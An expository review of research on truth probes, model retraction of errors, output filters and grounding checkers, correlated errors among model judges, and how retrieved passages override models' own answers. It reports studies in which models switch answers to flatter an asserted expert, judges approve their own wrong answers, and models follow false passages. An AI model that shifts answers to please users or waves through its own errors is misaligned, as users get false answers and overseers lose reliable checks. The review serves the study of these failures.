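Ying and colleagues call the switched answers sycophantic lies and suggest that the change may help explain why chat models flatter users. Calling them lies assumes that the model still believes its earlier answer. But someone who hears a different answer from a person with a doctorate in mathematics may change her mind, and a model might do something similar. If fine-tuning has trained it to treat an expert's word as evidence, its activations could represent the new answer as true, and a truth probe would not detect a lie.

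Training can change how a model internally represents the truth of a statement. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model imitate historical figures such as Darwin. They measured how it represented false statements that were accepted at the time, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the score by 0.05. A more thorough method, which trains the model on a written description of a character and then on the character's reflections about itself, raised it by 0.12.

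They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely. After this training, false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28. The truth direction also turned a long way (the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.58, where 1 means no change).

The model's behaviour did not follow these scores exactly. Researchers inserted a false claim as if the model had said it, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree". The model defended the claim 14% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 62% after the thorough character training, and 56% after the harmful training. The character training made the model defend false claims slightly more often than the harmful training did, with less than half the internal shift.

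For Hofweber and colleagues, this means that fine-tuning usually has a distinction to work with, but it doesn't settle what the distinction is for. Training could give a state the new function of making answers true without changing its direction. Comparing directions can't detect that change, so one has to examine what the state does when the model answers.

### When models take back a wrong answer

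*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studied retraction, defined as a model acknowledging an error immediately and without being asked. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the model's own replies to other questions contradicted. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City answers "Hillary Clinton", but names another place when asked separately where she was born. The researchers then put each wrong answer back after its question and let the model continue, to see whether it would retract the answer.

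The three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, seldom corrected themselves. They retracted 11% to 26% of their wrong answers to questions like the one about the politician, and 1.5% to 15% when asked to name a celebrity's child. Most of their retractions were justified.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe on right and wrong answers to three unrelated sets of questions. The probe did not separate the models' right answers from their wrong ones very well, but it was much better at predicting which answers they would retract. Models usually kept answers that the probe scored as true and retracted those it scored as false. So when a model fails to retract "Hillary Clinton", it appears to represent the answer as correct at that moment rather than to be concealing an error, even though it can produce the contrary fact when asked directly.

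They then shifted the activation towards "false" or "true", only at the last token of the answer. Shifting it towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, while shifting it towards "true" brought retractions close to zero.

Shifting Llama along this direction changes how often it retracts wrong answers, even when it is forced to continue after the answer. In the politician set, Llama ended its reply straight after the answer 74% of the time without a shift, 99% after a shift towards "true" and 0.2% after a shift towards "false". A model that stops can't retract its answer, so Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer to make it continue. This alone raised the share of wrong answers Llama retracted from 26% to 57%. With "is" added, shifting the model one way raised the share to 97%, and shifting it the other way lowered it to 32%.

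The shift towards "false" made Llama more likely to retract its answers, but no better at recognising which ones were wrong. In the version with "is", only about half of the retractions after this shift concerned wrong answers, which is what one would expect if it retracted nearly everything.

Fine-tuning improved the model's choice of which answers to retract. After training on examples in which right answers continued with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer", Llama retracted 85% of its wrong answers to the politician questions, and 78% of the answers it retracted were wrong. The direction found before fine-tuning still controlled retraction, and the probe's scores matched the facts more closely. This is the clearest case of an add-on improving a distinction the model already used. However, the training and test questions were of the same kind, so the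 improvement may not extend to other subjects.

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length and often write something like "Wait, no". Many commercial chatbots are now reasoning models. They may retract far more often, but the same direction doesn't necessarily control their retractions.

Other interventions have had mixed results. In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's activations along truth-related directions while it generates an answer, and used it to reduce false output. Ying and colleagues later used 1,024 factual questions to compare a general direction with directions that worked for only one subject. They measured the difference between the log probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. Most single-subject directions increased this difference, by 0.05 on average, while the general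 direction reduced it by 0.07. The general direction best meets the standard of uniformity, but it may therefore fail the standard of use. All these effects were small, and they mostly strengthened answers the model already preferred.

A mismatch between a probe and the model's answer does not prove that the model is lying. According to *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), most of these mismatches occur when the probe or the answer is uncertain.

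### Truth, common opinion or likelihood

If a probe reliably gives high scores to true statements, the direction it found could represent truth, what most writers agree on, or how likely somebody is to assert the statement. "The city of Paris is in France" would score high on all three.

Negated statements help to separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model could well assign "France" a higher probability than "Australia", because "Paris" and "France" often occur together and hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Australia. Yet probes from the middle layers rank the true statement, the one with "Australia", higher. Yang and Jia also report that a model's uncertainty predicts retraction much less well than the probe does, which would be odd if the probe measured only likelihood.

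Servedio and colleagues tested likelihood more directly by using false statements that the model found more plausible. Azaria and Mitchell had often replaced part of a true statement at random, producing sentences such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Servedio and colleagues had the model compute the perplexity of every alternative, a measure of how improbable it finds the wording, and favoured the plausible ones. They also left out facts for which the model did not rank the true version among the most plausible. In a separate test, they used answers the model had generated itself. They concluded that the earlier findings held up only partly and that probes still had difficulty with the model's own answers. Some of the early success therefore probably came from false statements that were too easy to spot.

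It is harder to rule out that the probes track common opinion. The historical errors that Sturgeon and colleagues tested scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, which had added only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. This may be because many people once believed them, or only because claims about aether differ in other ways from the simple statements that set the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track coherence or the likelihood that a statement appears in text.

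The direction that truth probes find may instead represent something like "correct according to the relevant texts". Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the others, and one kind consisted of statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". That event is fictional, so a direction shared by that sentence and a statement about the boiling point of water can't represent only how the world is.

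To test directly whether a probe tracks common opinion, researchers could train it on uncontroversial facts, then apply it to popular misconceptions, like those Lin and colleagues collected for TruthfulQA, and to the corrections. If the myths scored higher, the probe would be tracking opinion. If the corrections scored higher, the result would be less clear, because corrections of most famous myths are also common on the web. The best test cases would be errors that nearly all writers share but that the model could correct using other facts it has stored.

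A probe may also find whichever answer the model is expected to give. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told a model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. The probe's scores reversed, so false answers looked true. They then trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions so that it could not rely on the expected answer.

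Even this sturdier probe's classifications changed as conversations developed. After a scripted conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious, the probe began classifying denials of its consciousness as false. When two copies of a model argued, the classifications switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, and clearly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the representations follow the role a model is playing rather than a change in its beliefs. Consciousness is an awkward test because people dispute the right answer, but the scores also reversed after a conversation in which the model spoke of the power of chakras and called itself a god.

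Sturgeon and colleagues found only small shifts when they prompted a model to speak as Darwin. This seems to conflict with the result from Lampinen and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues tracked the topics of the conversation, and the model had apparently already defended the claims in question.

Some of these shifts are appropriate. A chatbot that has just received the shop's new refund page ought to stop representing "30 days" as true, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* finds that truth directions are sensitive to context. But the representation can also change without new evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a dialogue between two language models in which one model's assertion shifted the other's representation of whether a statement was true. One could test what the shop's chatbot is sensitive to by showing it the new page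 in some conversations, having a customer merely insist on 14 days in others, and comparing how far each moves the score.

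## What do output filters check?

An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's finished answer before the user sees it. A company can use one to stop a false answer without knowing how the model represents that answer internally. Filters differ mainly in what they compare the answer with. Policy classifiers compare it with a list of topics or harms, support checkers with documents, uncertainty checks with the model's other answers to the same question, and rule checkers with a written policy translated into logic.

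### Policy classifiers

A policy classifier sorts messages into predefined categories, such as hate speech. Meta introduced one in *Llama Guard* (2023). *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes Llama Guard as a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It takes the user's prompt and the main model's answer, and predicts which categories they belong to. Because a company can supply its own categories, the same classifier can serve a bank and a children's website. It can misinterpret a category or a message, so its classifications are not guaranteed to be correct.

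NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, turns the user's message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar examples among those the developer has stored, and runs the script attached to them. "Can I send these back?" might match a stored request about refunds. If the closest example doesn't fit what the customer meant, the toolkit runs the wrong script.

A policy classifier doesn't check the length of the refund period. It passes both "You have 14 days" and "You have 30 days" because both are harmless remarks about shopping. If its policy forbids medical advice, it will block a correct dose along with an incorrect one. A format check has the same limitation. Dong and colleagues describe a third toolkit, Guardrails AI, which tests whether an answer has the required structure and asks the model to try again if it doesn't. Both 14 and 30 would satisfy a rule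 that the answer must contain a whole number of days.

Dong and colleagues include hallucination in their requirements but leave out accuracy because it is arguably not the guardrail's responsibility. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), however, credits NeMo's safety rails with preventing misinformation. A topic classifier cannot prevent misinformation, but *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) also describes a fact-checking rail for applications that retrieve documents. Knowing that a chatbot "has guardrails" is therefore no guide to its accuracy unless one also knows which ones the company switched on.

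### Support checkers

A support checker takes an answer and one or more documents and estimates whether the answer follows from them. Engineers call an answer "grounded" if it does. If the shop's refund page doesn't mention the condition of returned goods, "Shoes must be unworn" is not grounded, even if the shop really has that rule. An answer that repeats a mistake on the page is grounded.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a checker of this kind. According to *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the customer's program supplies a source, a question and the model's answer, and receives a score for grounding and another for relevance. In its example, the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" should get a low grounding score. "The capital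 of UK is London" is grounded but should get a low relevance score. The customer sets a minimum for each score, between 0 and 0.99, and the filter can block any answer that scores below either minimum.

A support checker has to check what a figure refers to as well as whether it appears in the source. In another of AWS's examples, a bank's document lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, and the model gives it as the card's transaction charge. The answer is ungrounded because it attaches the figure to the wrong charge. A checker can also wrongly penalise a sound inference. In AWS's default Classic tier, anything the source doesn't state lowers the score, including reasonable inferences. "You bought these three weeks ago, so it's too late" could lose points even when the page sets a 14-day limit. AWS offers a newer tier that can handle reasoning.

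Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded" and a slower one that adds an explanation. An optional correction feature rewrites the unsupported part of an answer. If the answer gives a patient's name as Kevin and the source gives it as Jane, the feature returns "The patient name is Jane." Unlike a filter that only blocks answers, one that corrects them can meet both of Nozick's conditions.

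*Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a Microsoft blog post published at the launch, claimed that the product identifies and corrects inaccuracies. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reported a more modest claim from Microsoft, that the tool improves agreement with the source documents but doesn't guarantee perfect results. Improving agreement with the documents corrects inaccuracies only when the documents themselves are accurate.

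Dong and colleagues left Microsoft's and similar commercial products out of their review because the makers had not published enough for others to reproduce them. But the published methods show how one can compute support. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) describes one based on sentence similarity. It compares each sentence aᵢ of the answer with every sentence cⱼ of the source, keeps the highest similarity, and averages over the answer's k sentences:

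groundedness = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ Sim(aᵢ, cⱼ).

An average score can hide an invented sentence. If nine sentences score 0.95 and an invented one scores 0.30, the answer averages about 0.89. Similarity is also a poor measure of support, since "Customers have 30 days to return goods" closely resembles "Customers have 14 days to return goods". The paper describes an alternative called natural language inference, in which a model trained for the task judges whether one text entails another, that is, whether the second must be true if the first is.

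In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned to detect groundedness were about as accurate as GPT-4o and far faster. They define groundedness as strict support by the supplied context, so the task tests reading comprehension rather than knowledge of the world.

### Uncertainty checks

When a company has no document to compare an answer with, it can ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the best-known check of this kind in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The check extends the idea behind the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested.

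The program samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. If K is the number of answers and group k contains |Cₖ| of them, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the group's share as pₖ = |Cₖ|/K and the semantic entropy as

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

Suppose the shop's chatbot answers the refund question ten times. Six answers mean 30 days, three mean 14 days and one means 28 days. With natural logarithms, the entropy is H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten had different meanings, H would be log 10, about 2.30, and if all ten had the same meaning, it would be 0. A filter can withhold the answer when H exceeds a chosen threshold. The answers are grouped by meaning because "30 days", "a month, or 30 days to be exact" and "thirty days" are different strings,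 and entropy computed over strings would count them as disagreement.

Comparing meanings takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers, for example, form 45 pairs.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only some hallucinations, which they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are arbitrary, so another attempt would probably produce a different one. An invented birthday is a typical case, but a popular myth doesn't count because the model repeats it every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. The entropy is then zero, as it would be if the answer were right.

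Such errors are common. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, about two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers got past the two-answer safeguard. More samples would have caught some of these, but none of the errors a model makes every time. The check can also flag correct answers. If a user asks for the name of a French city and the model answers Paris, Lyon and Lille on different attempts, the entropy is high even though every answer is right.

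In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595 at separating hallucinations from sound answers (guessing would give 0.5). A method that combines it with 30 other measurements reached 0.825 in its best run. The researchers were promoting the combined method and used their own benchmark, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere, but the result is a reason not to rely only on disagreement between a model's answers.

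*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own output distribution. It therefore cannot respond to a change in the world that has not reached the model. If the base model behind the shop's chatbot produced "30 days" every time before the policy changed, it will still do so every time afterwards, and the entropy will be zero in both cases.

### Rule checkers

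AWS also sells a filter, Automated Reasoning checks, that uses formal logic to test answers against rules. AWS promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate in its December 2024 launch announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*. AWS's technical documentation describes what the proof covers.

First, the customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook. The program extracts rules and variables from it and writes them in a formal language. The example in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* is a rule that if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, then she is eligible for parental leave. An employee writes that she is full-time, has been there for 18 months and wants to know whether she can take the leave, and the model replies that she can. The check then has two steps:

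1. Several language models translate the exchange into values for the variables. Here the premises are that she is full-time and that her time in the job is 18 months, and the claim is that she is eligible.
2. A solver, which is a program that works out whether logical statements can be true together, tests the claim against the rules. In this case the claim follows, and the result is VALID.

If the claim contradicts the rules, the result is INVALID. If the rules allow it to be either true or false, the result is SATISFIABLE, which usually means the answer leaves out a condition. Other results indicate contradictory premises or an ambiguous translation. The program only returns the result, so the customer's own software has to show the answer, withhold it or send it back to the model with the rule it broke.

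The solver in step 2 applies logical rules exactly. *Position* (2026) contrasts such programs with learned judges, which always accept some wrong answers, and argues that a language model may safely do the translating if a sound program makes the final decision. This is right about the translated statement, but the customer reads the original sentence. If the translation turns "2 years" into "2 months", the solver's result will be valid for 2 months but may be wrong for the original sentence. AWS acknowledges that the translation can contain errors and reports a confidence score, which is the share of its models that produced equivalent translations. This score is another measure of agreement, so it misses mistakes that the models share.

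The result also depends on how completely the rules describe the policy. Suppose the parental leave rule is the only one, and the model tells an employee with six months in the job that she is eligible. The rule covers only people with more than 12 months, so it doesn't contradict this answer, and the result is SATISFIABLE when it should be INVALID. Catching the error requires a second rule saying that nobody else is eligible. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes another gap, in which a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim that he may submit homework late. The check might find this claim valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

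In November 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Even if a customer achieves 99%, the figure is hard to use without the share of wrong answers the filter lets through, because a filter that accepts everything also detects every correct response. A later announcement, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), is more informative about the limits, since it says the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

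### What a filter gains and what it costs

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsupported. A filter catches 80% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 900.

| | Released | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 20 | 80 |
| Supported answers | 855 | 45 |

Users now see 875 answers, and 20 of them are unsupported, so the error rate has fallen from 10% to about 2.3%. The price is 45 good answers that nobody gets to read. In general, if e is the error rate before filtering, c the share of errors caught and f the share of good answers blocked, the error rate among released answers is

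e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

The same filter makes a worse trade-off when the model is better. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are unsupported, it blocks 8 of them and about 50 good ones. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, but users lose about six good answers for every unsupported one blocked. Raising the threshold on a grounding score catches more unsupported answers but usually blocks more good ones too.

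How much a second filter helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If it also catches 80% of unsupported answers, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, only 4 of the 20 remaining errors get past it and the error rate drops to 0.5%. All 20 get past if it misses exactly the same errors. It may still block another 5% of the good answers, which would raise the error rate slightly, to 2.4%.

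### When checker and model make the same mistakes

Checkers are often language models, and there is a good deal of evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, of 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

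Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever they matched its own. It also marked down more accurate models for correct answers that differed from its own.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote selects the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

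*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that a judge chosen at random from eight language models accepted 93.1% of right answers to mathematics problems but also 50.7% of wrong ones. With these rates instead of the invented ones, filtering the 1,000 answers would reduce the share that are wrong from 10% to 5.7%, not to 2.3%. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 53.4%, which would leave about 5.8% of the accepted answers wrong. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made independent mistakes, at least six would have accepted only about 15% of the wrong answers.

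A model is a particularly poor judge of its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. They accepted 71% of the wrong ones. To test whether the models would accept nearly any answer, Jin and colleagues also had each one judge wrong answers from the other five without telling it which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the judge's own. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of comparable errors of its own.

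When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the judge model solve the problem afresh, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time, so its mistake was usually not due to deferring to the answer it was shown. Checks worked better when they depended on a single visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. In a trial of these checks, the models withdrew their approval from 24% of the wrong answers they had accepted and 12% of the right ones.

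These results come from small models on a hard task, and Jin and colleagues found much less false acceptance on everyday images. They still provide the overlap that Reynolds's proposed comparison of two checkers depends on. They don't test his prediction, because the judges differed in accuracy and nobody measured how much each one improved a finished system.

Shared mistakes are especially damaging when the system uses the judge's verdict to rewrite the answer. Jin and colleagues let the models judge and revise their answers over five rounds. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the judge's approval, while at most 6% had been corrected.

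Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains mathematically why repeated checks bring so little. The errors that survive one check are the ones that tend to fool the checker, so the next check faces a harder set. If there is a share s of errors that the checker never catches, then even an unlimited number of checks, none of which ever blocks a good answer, leaves an error rate of

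es / (es + 1 − e).

With e at 10% and s at 10%, the rate cannot fall below 1.1%. In one of Han's simulations, half of the answers are wrong and each check passes 30% of the wrong ones. Five independent checks would reduce the error rate to 0.24%, but with a moderate correlation between their verdicts it is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. The data are invented, and real correlations may be higher or lower. Han's advice to change the checker or the evidence it sees, rather than run the same checker again, follows from the formula whatever the size of the correlations.

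Researchers disagree about whether checkers miss more errors as models improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that they do, because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared a large and a small Llama model at a fixed threshold and found that 16 of 19 scoring models passed the large model's wrong answers more often. The difference vanished when the threshold was reset so that 90% of each model's right answers passed. At least part of the effect may therefore come from keeping a filter's old settings after replacing the model it checks.

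### Is blocking a false answer the same as assessing its truth?

A support checker has an advantage over a model that judges from memory because it receives a document. But the model that wrote the answer has often received the same document, in which case a mistake in the document affects both. For example, the shop might install a support checker and give it either the current refund page or last year's. The true refund period is 14 days in both cases.

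| Page supplied to the filter | Answer | Filter's action | Result for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (14 days) | "14 days" | Passes | True answer |
| Current (14 days) | "30 days" | Blocks | No answer |
| Last year's (30 days) | "14 days" | Blocks | No answer, although the model was right |
| Last year's (30 days) | "30 days" | Passes | False answer |

In all four cases, the result depends on whether the answer matches the page, and the actual refund period affects it only through what the page says. The filter makes the same comparison when it blocks "30 days" using the current page as when it blocks the true answer using last year's page, so blocking "30 days" does not amount to finding it false.

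One can object that people also check sentences against documents. A newspaper's fact-checker does this, and some of her documents are out of date. If matching a sentence to a document never counts as assessing its truth, she hardly ever assesses the truth of anything. Fisher's verification criterion allows for this objection because it can be met even with poor sources.

However, the fact-checker treats the page as evidence about the refund period, so she looks for a newer page if a colleague tells her that the policy changed last week or if she sees an old date at the bottom. The filter uses the page as its standard, and nothing it computes could count against the page. AWS's grounding check combines all the sources it receives and evaluates them together. If a program mistakenly supplied both versions of the refund page, "14 days" and "30 days" would each have a supporting sentence, and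 the documentation mentions no step for working out which page is current.

An example in Microsoft's documentation shows how easily a correction can go wrong. A user asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The expected correction is "The interest rate is 4.5%." Without the date, this is a statement about today's rate, which the source doesn't support and which may be false. The model's original answer of 5% could even have been right.

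A rule checker could prove a wrong answer if it used outdated rules. AWS lets customers attach a fixed, numbered version of a policy to the filter. If the shop rewrites its policy but forgets to attach the new version, the solver will correctly deduce from the old rules that a customer can return shoes after three weeks.

A filter that blocks a false answer has therefore checked whether the source documents support it. This assesses truth only to the extent that something keeps those documents in line with the facts, and in these products that is the customer's job. Microsoft tells its users to make sure that their sources are accurate and up to date. In the example of 1,000 answers, the 855 good ones are good only in that the documents support them. If the documents behind 40 of them are out of date, 60 of the 875 released answers are bad, or nearly 7%. Even a perfect support checker would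 release those 40.

Developers can give a filter some of what the fact-checker has. It could reject pages older than a certain date, or compare the page with a second source that different people maintain. Each added check could catch another kind of mistake in the page. The shop would probably gain most if the filter read the refund period from the database the shop's tills use, because a customer would soon dispute a wrong figure at the counter and somebody would correct it.

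## Do retrieved documents control the answer?

A filter compares the model's finished answer with the refund page. Retrieval supplies the page before the model writes the answer, so the model can use it. One can test whether the model uses the page by changing it and asking again.

### From a question to a cited answer

Retrieval usually takes five steps:

1. A program splits the company's documents into passages, often of about a hundred words. A small neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
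2. When a question arrives, the program computes its embedding and looks for the passages with the closest ones. Many systems also count the words that the question and a passage share, which helps with names and product codes.
3. The program places the best few passages in the model's input, with the question and usually an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model generates an answer in the usual way, one token at a time.
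5. If the company wants citations, the model adds the number of a passage after each sentence, or another program looks for a matching passage afterwards.

Retrieval can fail before the model starts writing. If the program splits the refund page between the heading "Shoes" and the sentence "You have 14 days", the second passage no longer mentions shoes, and the search may miss it. Longer passages avoid this but bring in more irrelevant text. The search also ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, so last year's refund page can rank as high as this year's.

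Some early designs trained the model and the search together. REALM (Google, 2020) hid words in ordinary text and learned to find documents that helped it fill the gaps. The original retrieval-augmented generation model (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the same year, learned from questions and their answers. DeepMind's RETRO consulted a database throughout pre-training, through connections built into the network, and predicted text about as well as networks 25 times its size. It could be smaller partly because it didn't need to store as many facts in its weights.

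Today's chatbots mostly search by tool call. The model writes the query itself and can search again after reading the results. The company can replace the search engine without retraining the model. But unlike RETRO, the model was not trained with a database from the start, so to use the results it must rely on its general ability to continue a text and on later fine-tuning.

### The 2020 formula

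Lewis and colleagues treated the choice of document as uncertain. Their model computes an answer's probability separately for each retrieved document and then takes a weighted sum:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(document | question) × p(answer | question, document).

The first factor is the document's weight, which is calculated from the similarity scores using the same kind of exponential formula that turns a model's raw scores into token probabilities.

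Suppose the search finds both of the shop's refund pages. The new one has a weight of 0.7 and yields "14 days" with probability 0.9. The old one has a weight of 0.3 and yields "14 days" with probability 0.1. The total probability of "14 days" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If every other answer is "30 days", the customer gets the wrong figure about a third of the time.

Even if the model always gave the figure on the page, the total would rise only to 0.7, because the old page would still have a weight of 0.3. Deleting the old page would raise the total to 0.9 without any change to the model.

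The formula also shows how the search can learn from answers. Training raises the probability of the recorded answer, partly by moving weight to the documents that made that answer likely. When the recorded answer is "14 days", the new page contributes 0.63 of the 0.66, or about 95%. This is more than its weight of 70%, so training increases its weight. But if the records still gave "30 days" as the right answer, the same procedure would shift weight to the old page.

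Most current systems put all the passages into the input at once, so no such sum takes place. The model can then compare the two pages and use the date on the new one. Without the sum, though, nobody can read off how much each page contributed, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

### Changing the document

A chatbot that answers "14 days" with the retrieved page in its input may have taken the figure from the page or from memory, meaning what training stored in its weights. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark gives models a long document and has other models judge whether the document supports their answers. A high score shows that the answers agree with the documents, but when the model's memory also agrees with them, the score doesn't show which source the model used.

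Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, separated the influence of a retrieved passage from that of the model's own knowledge by making them disagree. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. Then they altered the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. Drug doses ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times as much. Six models answered each question with and without the passage.

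| Model | Only memory right: kept its answer | Only memory right: followed the passage | Only passage right: followed the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 79% |

In the remaining cases the model gave a third answer. The right-hand column shows retrieval working as hoped. On news questions, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time without a passage and 97% of the time with the correct one. The middle column shows that false passages often displaced answers the model had got right by itself.

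The models followed a retrieved passage less often when its answer was further from their own, and when they had given their own answer a higher probability. For example, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without a passage, it answered 20 mg, but the reference answer is 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg when the passage gave that dose. When the passage gave a wrong dose, it rejected 3, 12 and 300 mg but accepted 45 mg.

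These models date from 2024. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer ones on 450 questions, mostly about who made a film or a book and what kind of work it is. Each question came after a single false sentence that named another person or thing of the same type as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Even for the 150 best-known subjects, four of the five models tested followed it at least 94% of the time.

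These results do not show that models have become more deferential since GPT-4o, because ClashEval included absurd values, which are easier to reject, and some of the newer questions were so obscure that a model may have had no answer of its own. The set-up also makes a large difference. When Jeripity Venkata had the models answer first, then presented the same false sentence as a new source contradicting their answers, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, and all five models held on to well-known facts more often than obscure ones.

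Differences of this kind may explain why earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored altered passages about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues later found that models followed them 96% of the time. Longpre's team changed only a name in each passage, so the other details still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

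Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, edited passages from a real search and found that models usually followed the edited text. They first had a model answer a question from five retrieved passages. If the answer contained a number or date that also appeared in the passages, they replaced it there with a different value and asked again. A model that then gave the new value must have used the passages, while one that repeated the old value had answered from memory.

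Six open models with up to 14 billion parameters repeated the old value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be decided. About a fifth of the cases could not be decided, usually because the second answer contained neither value. Within one family of models, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. It also depended on how far the researchers moved a date. For the largest model, it was 8.5% when they moved dates by two to five years and 17.6% for shifts of more than a century. The test therefore counts some sensible rejections of impossible dates as failures to use the document.

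A 7-billion-parameter model usually followed the passages even when it could produce the original value from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested this by asking it the same questions without passages. It gave the original value in 220 cases, and in 191 of these it switched to the false value when the passages changed.

The experiment also shows that such a test can easily mislead. At first the researchers edited only the body of each passage. A passage about the 2016 Olympics might give the year as 2029 under a heading that still read "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that took "2016" from the heading was counted as answering from memory. When the researchers also edited the headings and dropped questions that contained the value, the 7-billion-parameter model's measured rate of answering from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

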